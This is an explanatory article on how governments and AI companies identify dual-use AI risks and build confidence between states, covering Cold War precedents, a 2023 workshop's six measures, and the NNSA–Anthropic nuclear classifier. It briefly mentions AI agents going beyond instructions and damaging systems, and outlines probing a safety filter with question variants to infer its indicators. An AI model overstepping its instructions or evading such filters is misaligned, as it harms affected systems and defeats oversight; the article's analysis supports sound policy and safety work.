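# How governments and AI companies jointly identify dual-use risks and build confidence between states

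## Dual-use risks, confidence-building measures and why companies are needed for both

A dual-use capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can be used both for legitimate work and to cause serious harm. The private companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, decide who may use them and are the first to see what they can do. Governments hold most of the knowledge about the weapons and adversaries that such models might help. In recent years, governments and companies have begun to test models together, exchange sensitive information and report incidents to each other. The purpose is partly diplomatic, because a state that can show what its companies' models do, and how it limits them, gives rival states less reason to assume the worst.

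Most of the concern is about a few fields. In cybersecurity, a model that finds software flaws helps network owners repair them and intruders break in. In biology, a model that can plan and correct laboratory work with viruses is useful to a vaccine developer, and possibly to someone who wants to make a pathogen spread more easily. Nuclear physics is a harder case because much of the science behind reactors and weapons has been public for decades, so the risk depends on whether a model adds the parts that states keep secret.

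A model's capabilities are distinct from its safety measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, and the refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. Developers can improve a model's capabilities while its safety measures hardly change.

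Harm can come from misuse, from accidents or unauthorised actions, or from misjudgement between states, and the remedy depends on the source. Misuse is the most familiar: a criminal, a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service uses a model to do something it could not have done, or not as easily, with other tools. Specialists call that difference uplift. Accidents and unauthorised actions can happen without ill will. For example, an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser, may go beyond its instructions and damage a system that its operators never meant to touch. Misjudgement between states occurs when a government notices an intrusion or a sudden advance in a rival's laboratories, mistakes it for preparation to attack, and reacts accordingly.

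One event can involve more than one of these risks. If an agent strays into a foreign electricity company's network during a test, its developer sees an accident, but the other country's government may well see sabotage. Sisson makes a similar point about military systems in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. A crisis may begin with a technical failure or with a government's deliberate, accidental or unauthorised decision, but other states see only what the machine did.

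### Cold War origins

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) grew out of this problem of interpretation. A CBM is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the chance of conflict by making a rival's conduct or intentions easier to interpret. A state can take such a step alone, with one rival or with many. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adopt four categories of CBM: communication and information-sharing, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations.

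The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Soviet and American diplomats had discussed accidental war and surprise attack since 1954 with little result, in part because both governments made their proposals part of broad plans for general disarmament. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed that. According to the official account that accompanies the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the United States suggested in December 1962 that the two sides could consider measures against accidental war separately from those broader plans. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

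The hotline between Washington and Moscow used modest equipment. A telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected teleprinters in the two capitals, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Each government agreed to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. When ordinary diplomatic channels were too slow, each leader could use the line to ask whether the other had ordered what his forces appeared to be doing, though it could not make him believe the answer. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

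At sea, the doubt was about people lower down the chain of command. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), American and Soviet ships bumped one another in the late 1960s, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening movements. The Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* describes how a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS Walker in May 1967. One line of speculation at the State Department was that the destroyer's captain was under general orders to harass the American ships and had come too close by accident. The episode shows how little a collision reveals about intent, since the harassment may have been policy even if the impact was a mistake.

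The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the US Navy Secretary and the commander of the Soviet Navy signed in May 1972, required both navies to avoid collisions, keep out of each other's formations and not hinder ships that were launching or landing aircraft. Russia Matters' *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* also lists a ban on simulated attacks and on aerobatics over ships among the agreement's terms. With these rules, captains could tell routine shadowing from a breach, and admirals could raise breaches at the annual review that the agreement provided for.

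That yearly meeting mattered a good deal. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how it survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy counted six violations in about a week around its ship Harlan County in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. The head of the navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim a breach of the accord. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the extravagant hospitality. Three years later Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that patterns of harassment stopped once they were raised at a review. Lehman had reason to speak well of his own arrangement, but he also described changes in how American aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

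The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts eleven other NATO members that reached similar agreements with Moscow. Such agreements have worked less well elsewhere. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents between them continued.

On land, states needed to know whether troops massing near a border had come to train or to invade. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting observers remained voluntary. Neighbours could now treat an unannounced concentration of troops as a warning sign, though they had no sure way to check that an announced exercise was only an exercise. The Stockholm Document of 1986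 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice to 42 days and required states to invite observers to exercises of more than 17,000 troops. It also allowed any participant to demand an inspection, which the host had no right to refuse, so states could now check a rival's announcements.

### What separates a CBM from a treaty or a law

Arms control, as Horowitz and Scharre use the term, consists of agreements to forgo developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. A confidence-building measure (CBM) can reduce doubt about a weapon without removing it. The two overlap, and Kennedy (1963) described the hotline as a step forward in arms control, but the difference matters in practice because a ban fails if one side can cheat undetected. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) therefore rejects a total ban on military AI as unworkable, but argues that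 states could prohibit some applications if they agreed which ones and could verify compliance. A CBM can start with less agreement and verification, because a state whose rival ignores a hotline or sends a false notice loses some time and trust but keeps its forces.

Domestic regulation governs what companies owe to customers and the public, while CBMs concern how states deal with one another, a distinction that Shoker and colleagues draw explicitly. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) place CBMs among the voluntary instruments available to states, beside treaties, national laws and export controls. The same test of a model may serve both purposes. A law can require a company to run the test, but the test builds confidence abroad only if another state learns something from it and has reason to believe the result.

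CBMs also depend on a shared interest, and often fall short even where one exists. India and China had agreements on conduct along their disputed border when their troops clashed there in 2020. CNAS judges that the agreements did not prevent the fighting but probably reduced deaths, since both sides generally refrained from using firearms. CBMs have a poorer record in cyberspace, where states have disagreed on basic definitions and some have wanted to keep their freedom of action. This matters for AI because cyber operations are among its most obvious dual uses.

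### From autonomous weapons to general-purpose models

Horowitz and several co-authors began to apply the idea to military AI. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) proposed CBMs as one way to manage the unforeseen risks of competition between armed forces. Horowitz's paper with Scharre followed in January 2021. In the same month, *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) proposed them to the new American administration.

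These proposals arose more from worry about haste and confusion than about an "AI arms race". Armed forces that fear falling behind may cut short their testing and field unreliable systems. An autonomous drone in a contested area may do something that no commander intended, and the other side cannot know it was unintended. In a later article, on which Shoker and colleagues rely, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn distinguish accidents, in which a system malfunctions, from inadvertent escalation, in which people use a system inappropriately and make a situation worse. They add a third category, unintentional conflict, in which uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour prevents states from signalling clearly to each other.

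The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 accord. Outsiders cannot inspect a drone's code, which makes a ban hard to verify, but they can watch what the drone does. Rules about behaviour therefore suit autonomous systems better than rules about software. States might agree, for instance, that autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon. Horowitz and Scharre concede that such rules collapse when states gain by breaking them. Before the First World War, the law of the sea required warships to follow set procedures for treating merchant crews. Submarines could not comply without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

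The other suggested measures have drawbacks too. States could publish how they test military AI, which might discourage reckless deployment, but a rival that learned to test well would also field better weapons. They could mark autonomous vehicles with lights or radio signals, but they would need an incentive to mark them truthfully. They could pledge that humans will control every decision to launch nuclear weapons, although a state that feared losing its leadership in a first strike might want an automatic response.

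Some of these proposals gained support. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the American Political Declaration on military AI of February 2023 is the most comprehensive confidence-building measure (CBM) that states have jointly adopted for military AI. Work on an incidents agreement went more slowly. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports a grant of $100,000 to CNAS to study the feasibility of such an agreement. At the resulting workshop, one person guessed that the participants had spent more hours on CBMs for autonomous systems that day than everyone combined had spent before then.

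General-purpose models do not fit the assumptions behind these proposals. A navy owns its ships and can discipline their captains, but private firms build most of the leading AI models. Shoker and colleagues conclude that many CBMs therefore need parties beyond governments, and their workshop produced six measures that companies or states could adopt. Existing forums are also a poor fit. The United Nations talks on certain conventional weapons deal with weapons, and a chatbot that writes software does not clearly count as one. Developers also often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so it is unclear at the outset what there is to declare.

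The proposed incidents agreement relies on observation, which is also much less effective for AI. A ship's crew can see another ship manoeuvre, but a network intrusion may go unnoticed for months, and its victim may never learn whether a person or a model directed it. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who replied to Sisson in the same publication, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses is likely to sit on both civilian and military networks, and even among military platforms an outsider can hardly tell which ones contain AI. Enough transparency to resolve this might expose weaknesses or invite espionage, so one or both sides would refuse it. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) lists AI's dual-use character among the causes of the deadlock in global talks on military AI.

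### What the company knows and what the state knows

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model gives fluent answers to questions about designing nuclear weapons. They can establish how often it does so, which prompts get past its safeguards, and whether the previous model did the same. They can also look for signs that customers have asked similar questions. But they cannot easily establish whether the model supplies the information that a would-be bomb maker lacks, or whether its answers are correct, because the correct answers are secret.

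Specialists in a government weapons laboratory can judge whether an AI model's answer about weapons is right and whether it matters. They may also know, from intelligence, who is looking for such help and how far they have got. But a specialist who tells the company that an answer is right has confirmed a secret, and one who explains why it matters may reveal how the government came to know. Without access to the model, the specialists cannot tell how reliably it produces the answer or whether an unreleased version does better.

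Companies and governments cannot answer some questions about dual-use risks using only their own information. The danger of a model's answer depends on whether it is correct, whether the model gives it reliably despite safeguards, and whether anyone who wants it could act on it. A company working alone may raise an alarm over facts found in any library or miss an important detail that looks harmless, while a government working alone may prepare for a capability that no model has. In cybersecurity, too, a company sees suspicious activity on its accounts, and an intelligence agency may know which foreign service is behind it.

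*Beyond corporate promises*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues for closer cooperation because the US government often gained earlier technologies by funding and developing them, while private companies hold the information about frontier AI. It recommends that agencies share intelligence about cyber threats and their experience in securing facilities, since a foreign state that stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could adapt the model to its own ends. If sharing intelligence would reveal its sources, agencies could still share good practice. The paper also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, renamed CAISSI in 2026, keep working with national laboratories on tests that use classified data on chemical and biological risks.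 It cites the National Nuclear Security Administration's evaluations of models from Anthropic, an American developer, as a working example.

Companies would also have to share information with the government, but their incentives to do so are weaker. They may conceal new capabilities from competitors and embarrassing incidents from everyone. CSET therefore proposes a government body to receive sensitive reports and pass them to agencies that can act, along with protection for whistleblowers. It describes the whole programme as cheap and low-risk, which is plausible for shared security advice but less so for secret knowledge of capabilities. CSET acknowledges that Washington might want "strategic ambiguity" about what its companies' models can do, at least for a time, but warns that excessive secrecy could create mistrust abroad.

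Cooperation that helps one government understand dual-use risks may make its rivals more anxious, particularly if they see intelligence agencies working with leading AI companies but learn nothing of the results. A confidence-building measure requires sharing some of those results with rivals, who have good reason to doubt what they are told.

### The precedent of the chemical industry

Private firms have worked inside an international security regime before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, covers substances that industry needs. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes and is also a precursor of mustard gas. The negotiators therefore defined chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted uses and holds it in types and quantities consistent with those uses.

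Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments collect declarations from plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts and forward them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors then visit plants, including private ones, and compare what they find with the declarations. Chemical companies helped make this system workable. Their representatives met negotiators at a conference in Canberra in 1989, firms opened plants for trial inspections, and the main American trade association supported ratification. Companies had an interest in protecting their industry's reputation and their trade secrets, and the convention includes rules to protect confidential business information. Inspections also gave states a way to check whether a neighbour's pesticide plant was being used to make chemical weapons.

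The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that commercial secrecy need not rule out inspection, but it is a poor precedent for AI in other respects. Inspectors can check a chemical plant's stocks against its records, whereas someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. The convention lists substances that chemists had understood for decades, while a new version of a model may have a dangerous ability that the previous version lacked. Governments had also made and used chemical weapons themselves, so they knew what to look for before they approached industry. With frontier models, the company's own staff are often the first to see a dangerous ability.

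The greatest difference is that chemical inspectors work for an international body under a treaty that binds rivals equally, while CAISI works for the United States. The Chinese and Russian governments may read CAISI's findings, but they have no comparable right to send their own inspectors.

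## The 2023 OpenAI and Berkeley workshop: six measures for AI companies and states

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop that was an early attempt to adapt CBMs to general-purpose models. OpenAI published the proceedings on 1 August 2023, naming 23 authors from the two hosts, Anthropic, Microsoft, the open-model hosting company Hugging Face, and four think tanks, including CNAS and CSET. People from government also took part, and some participants preferred to remain anonymous. No named author gave a Chinese or Russian affiliation, so the proceedings record what mostly American specialists thought rival states might accept.

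Shoker and colleagues write that their list of measures is not exhaustive, that some measures are more feasible than others, and that the claims are not the views of any author's employer. Anthropic and Microsoft therefore did not commit themselves to anything by sending staff. The participants concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons and escalation through misperception. They left out cyber risks because legal scholars, NATO and the United Nations were already addressing them. That choice was defensible in 2023, but three years later AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

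### Hotlines and incident reports

An AI hotline would connect two governments, as the Moscow link did, but the caller would also need to ask whether a person or a machine was responsible. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 civilians. By their account, the commander of a nearby ship had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but did not pass on his assessment because he believed the Vincennes's Aegis identification system was better than his own judgement. If American officers at the scene could not separate the machine's error from their own, Iran had far less information with which to do so.

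Only states can run a hotline, since only a government can answer for its forces, although the engineers who know why a model misbehaved may work for a company. The obvious weakness is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. Some researchers thought Chinese officers believed that such contacts allowed the United States to behave brazenly. Another suggested that nobody in the Chinese system wanted to report bad news to their superiors. Shoker and colleagues conclude that a hotline may work only between states that already agree on what is dangerous, and that a third military power might exploit a crisis call between the other two. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is subject to the same doubts.

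Companies would do most of the incident sharing. A developer that discovered a failure, a near miss or a new form of misuse would tell other developers, who could check their own models for it. If governments were told too, they would be less likely to mistake a known malfunction for a hostile act. Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023, but most of their entries came from journalists. The participants wanted a similar database for international security, focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour.

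The workshop participants could not agree on what counts as an incident. A model that turns out to be able to design a biochemical agent has a new capability, whereas a spam campaign is large-scale misuse of an old one, and a single reporting rule may suit neither. It was also unclear why a company would report incidents, or how others could trust its reports without seeing trade secrets and users' data. Other industries protect such information with anonymised data, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties. The participants also suggested computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to cyberattacks, as a possible model, but someone would have to fund the staff to check the reports.

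### System cards and provenance

A system card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm to find its weaknesses. It should keep outsiders from overestimating or underestimating what the model can do, without giving them the model itself. Companies write most cards, but Shoker and colleagues suggest them for defence systems too, with a section on how operators may come to rely too much on the system. They cite the dispute over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon. A card might have narrowed the disagreement about the drone's capabilities, though it could not have settled how the drone was used in Libya.

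Outsiders can seldom check a system card. Companies often test the base model, the version before it is trained to behave well, but release only the later version, so readers cannot repeat the tests. Shoker and colleagues think this is especially serious between adversaries, who may have reasons to exaggerate or understate their models' abilities. They recommend joint red teaming as a supplement to the cards. They also suggest that states publish less sensitive information, such as minimum performance standards or the names of the officials who must approve a worrying capability.

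System cards have since become much longer. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its cyber capabilities. But publication still depends heavily on the company's goodwill. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025), an American digital-rights group, cites a journalist's finding that Google broke its 2023 promise to publish reports on all significant new public models. CDT expects such lapses to become more tempting because more capable models earn more, so delaying them for the sake of transparency costs more. CNAS (2025) also expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as the costs of transparency rise.

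Length does not guarantee usefulness either. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that readers draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. Solving a set of Olympiad mathematics problems does not show that a model reasons like a human mathematician. A defence ministry that misreads a cyber test in the same way may plan for a weapon that does not exist.

Provenance deals with a different misjudgement, in which a government acts on a forged recording or dismisses a genuine one. In March 2022 a fake video on social media showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. One remedy is to attach to a file a record of its origin, including any AI model used, and of later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops standards that use cryptography to tie such records to their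 files. A watermark links content to its origin less firmly. The developer makes its model embed unlikely patterns in its output, and someone who knows the patterns can look for them later.

Companies would have to build these tools, while states could promise to use them in their own diplomatic and security work, even if nobody else did. Shoker and colleagues concede that neither method is tamper-proof. Paraphrasing a text can remove its watermark, and ordinary compression can remove some image watermarks. A forger can also add a watermark to authentic material, which in a crisis might discredit a real photograph of troops at a border. Small developers may lack the money for such tools, and larger ones may fear that customers will dislike them.

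The political obstacle is probably worse. States often like a technology because others cannot trace its use to them. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* says that China's military appears ready to use deepfakes more systematically, which gives it little reason to label them. The lack of a label also doesn't show who made a video. Provenance is therefore much more useful for confirming that a government's own statements are authentic than for exposing a rival's forgeries.

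### Joint exercises and shared tests

In collaborative red teaming, a company opens its model to outsiders to test what it can do. Shoker and colleagues cite two examples: a public event planned for the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, with models from OpenAI, Google and others, and Locked Shields, a NATO cyber exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Testers of a language model often need little knowledge of machine learning, so diplomats and officers can see its abilities and failures for themselves, which should correct both alarm and complacency. But a rival state learns little from a NATO exercise it is not invited to, and the later joint testing by the American and British institutes has the same limitation.

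Table-top exercises do not require access to a model. Participants talk through an imagined crisis, such as an AI system misidentifying an aircraft, and learn whom the other side would call and what it would regard as an attack. Governments can hold these exercises officially or support them through Track 2 dialogue, which includes only people outside government. Shoker and colleagues admit that even simulations are difficult to organise where trust is low. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, nevertheless recommends table-top exercises with competitors as well as allies, so that each side can learn how the other interprets its signals.

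Games about AI have become a research method. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a series of games in which participants played companies and states. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across the games, and good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong incentives to compete. These results are evidence of how informed people expect a race to go. They do not show that playing made any two governments trust each other more, which would require officials from both to take part.

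The last measure, dataset and evaluation sharing, is mainly for companies. Developers would exchange dangerous requests that a model ought to refuse, along with tests of whether it does. Small firms that cannot afford specialists would benefit most. The aim is to stop a terrorist group from finding a model with weak safeguards, so the measure does more to prevent proliferation than misjudgement between states. At most, it might keep a government from mistaking a foreign company's poor safeguards for official indifference.

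American export rules restrict some of the relevant weapons information, so many companies test only with material the rules do not cover. Refusals also apply only to dangers someone has already identified. Shoker and colleagues still consider sharing fairly safe for now, if it is limited to public but hard-to-find information. They argue that rivals can cooperate on safety research while guarding their performance research.

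Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, doubt that safety and capability can be neatly separated. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them both better behaved and more useful. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers may also contain information that a state wants to keep from its rivals. Bucknall and his co-authors find verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation between adversaries. Their objection weakens the argument for sharing evaluations with a rival state more than the argument for sharing them among companies in one country.

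### Can a company reassure a foreign military?

Four of the six measures began as, or closely resemble, things that companies do for customers, regulators and one another. Calling them confidence-building measures (CBMs) assumes that they also work between states. One objection is that states need different information. A system card helps a bank decide whether to buy a chatbot, but a general in Beijing wants to know whether the Pentagon has connected the same model to a targeting system, and who can order it to act. The company may not know, and it cannot commit its government to anything.

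*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, a later essay by workshop co-author Miles Brundage, written before the 2024 American election, lists four things an outsider would need to believe about an AI developer. The first is that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or let its technology be stolen. The second is that its statements about risks and about how people use the system are complete and accurate. The third is that it has no present plan to harm others, and the fourth is that others would see a change of plan early enough to react. A system card contains evidence for the first point and an assertion of the second. It usually offers a foreign military little on the other two.

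A state can gain from predictability even if a rival's companies lack good intentions. Military analysts already study private companies as part of a rival's strength. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat human champions at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to a study quoted in Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). American analysts have similar reasons to study Chinese companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private companies won most contracts to build military tools on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. An accurate public account of such a model's faults would help a foreign analyst interpret a strange event involving it.

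A company's disclosures may also matter because its own government reads them. Shoker and colleagues observe that officials can hardly negotiate or give assurances about capabilities they do not know exist within their borders. The disclosures could then reassure a rival state indirectly, by giving diplomats accurate information to share.

This answer is good as far as it goes, but the AlphaGo example also counts against it. If Chinese officers regard an American company as an extension of the state, they may take its system card for official messaging and discount it. According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a signal's meaning comes from how a community uses it, not just from its literal content. A card becomes a measure between states when governments treat it as one, for example by confirming its main findings or discussing it in a dialogue. Imbrie, Daniels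 and Toner similarly hold that compatible messages from public and private leaders are more credible, but they warn that a company's interests may differ from its government's.

The proceedings leave that step largely undefined. In a summary published the following month, Shoker and colleagues wrote that each measure still needed a timetable, a division of roles between the public and private sectors, and staff with clear authority to run it. They also had no convincing incentive for the strongest states. One suggestion was to offer shared data to countries that accepted monitoring, but the United States and China already have plenty of data.

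### The disclosure dilemma

Suppose a company finds that its new model can carry out a long cyber intrusion by itself, and publishes the test results with a description of its safeguards. A rival government may be relieved to learn the model's limits, decide to build a similar model, or conclude that the company is bluffing. The company can influence this reaction by how it publishes the results, but cannot control it.

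A published evaluation is most likely to reassure a rival that had feared something worse. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises earlier mathematical work on technology races, in which revealing capabilities publicly reduced risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners on safety almost guaranteed victory. Published evaluations should therefore do more good while competitors believe they have time than once each believes the next model will decide the race, which is when governments would most want reassurance.

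Copying becomes more likely if the publication proves that something uncertain is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a laggard that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. When both are confident that it can be built and don't fear catastrophe enough, the laggard becomes desperate and the leader self-confident. Moderate doubt makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side is sure that the race can be won, but a spectacular test result removes some of that doubt.

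The laggard also learns from the result how far behind it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which the game had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. Those who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This fits an old worry about shifts in power between states, though governments may not behave like players in a laboratory game.

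But disclosure does not necessarily help a rival compete. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and his co-authors explain that both sides gained from fewer accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without exposing weapons secrets. The equivalent for AI would be to publish a safeguard in full and the dangerous capability only in outline. This would be hard because a convincing test of a safeguard has to show what the model does when the safeguard fails.

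Others suspect a bluff because of the sender's incentives. Quek writes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that people cannot credibly reveal private information when others know they have reason to misrepresent it. An AI company may exaggerate to impress investors, or play down a danger to avoid regulation. The usual remedy is a costly signal, which an insincere sender would be unwilling to send. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count public commitments to test models and large investments in testing facilities among these signals.

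Patell and Guest show why spending alone may not be enough. In their model, one state may acquire an AI system that would let it dominate another, and the other must decide whether to start a preventive war. The war would cost the first state *c*, and dominating would gain an aggressive state *V*. The first state can also send a signal that costs it *m* whatever happens later. A restrained state will pay up to *c* to avoid the war, while an aggressive state will pay up to *c* + *V* because it also expects to gain from dominating afterwards. An aggressive state will therefore pay for any signal that a restrained state would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it paid.

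A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise works better, provided that it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Even then, a restrained government may turn aggressive when its leaders change. If the rival would lose *L* by being dominated and *c* by fighting now, it holds back only while the chance of such a turn is no more than *c* divided by *L*. If it would lose ten times as much from domination as from war, a chance above 10% would be too high. This situation is much more extreme than publishing a system card, and Patell and Guest note that reassurance becomes easier when a rival doubts that such dominance is possible. But it explains why a military may admire a company's expensive testing programme and still distrust the government that could take over the model.

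The Mythos Preview card shows how these reactions can mix. Anthropic chose not to sell the model generally, which made its warning harder to dismiss as advertising. It instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before others built something similar. A foreign government whose firms were not among those partners could believe everything in the card and still think the arrangement gave others a head start. That country's developers also learned that the capability was achievable, while its analysts could not repeat the tests without access to the model.

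More detail makes a claim easier to check, but it often makes the technology easier to copy. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could examine the evidence and vouch for particular claims without releasing all of it, and that rivals could exchange information in small steps, with each side continuing only if the other reciprocates. He adds that no pre-release testing of a company's model had yet come close to the standard of proof he had in mind. Both sides would also have to accept the auditor, who would need access to weapons secrets to check claims about the most dangerous subjects.

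## Nuclear and biological risks: lending classified knowledge to companies

To check what an AI model can reveal about nuclear weapons, an auditor needs to know the secrets of building them. In the United States, many of the people with that knowledge work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. In April 2024, NNSA and Anthropic began a partnership to assess Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks. The partnership led to a tool that draws on the government's secret knowledge, although Anthropic never received the secrets.

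### Why a company cannot write the test alone

A private company has hardly any lawful way to compile the answers for its own test of an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. American officials have long held that this applies even to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. An engineer who wrote an accurate answer key might therefore create Restricted Data that the company may not keep on its servers or show to its testers.

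The answer key would also be dangerous, because it would list in one file the mistakes an amateur is likely to make and how to correct them. A thief who copied it would have little need for the model.

### How secret knowledge became a filter

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for about a year in a secure environment, where they could ask questions and judge answers too sensitive for an ordinary network. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had been looking for ways to run Claude safely in top secret settings. Anthropic's account gives no findings from this stage, so outsiders do not know whether any of Claude's answers would have helped someone make a weapon.

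NNSA then used what its testers had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. This was possible because an indicator need not contain the secret behind it, just as a customs officer can learn which goods to stop without learning what a weapons designer would do with them.

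Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It labels conversations as worrying or harmless as they happen, much as a spam filter screens email. Checking the classifier was harder than building it because neither side could show the other its best evidence. NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its customers' data.

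The partners decided to test the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used NNSA's example prompts to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless, then ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency's specialists checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

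In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Because every error was a missed query, a 5.2% miss rate produces a 3.8% overall error rate only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If the set held a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Raising no false alarms on 80 prompts is encouraging, but by the usual statistical standard it is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of between 3% and 4%.

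When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic as an experiment, the results were less clear-cut. It flagged people who were discussing events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic then used hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and the added context was enough to identify these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running, but they were writing deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful proliferator would avoid. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on live traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

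Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier matters at all. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she regards the company's promise as security theatre, since a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. Her argument is a good answer to the fear that Claude will leak classified documents, but it is less convincing about a model that collects scattered public facts or corrects a user's mistakes, since a model can do both without having seen anything secret. NNSA's red teaming may well have shown how much Claude helps in these ways. Without those results, the public evidence shows that the classifier recognises worrying conversations, but it remains unclear how dangerous Claude's answers would have been.

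Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. It did not name any company that had done so. Wider adoption would make it harder for a would-be bomb maker to switch to a less careful developer, but it would also give outsiders more filters to probe. If a filter visibly blocks answers, a user could send many versions of a question, note which ones are blocked, and infer some of the indicators.

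### What one alarm is worth

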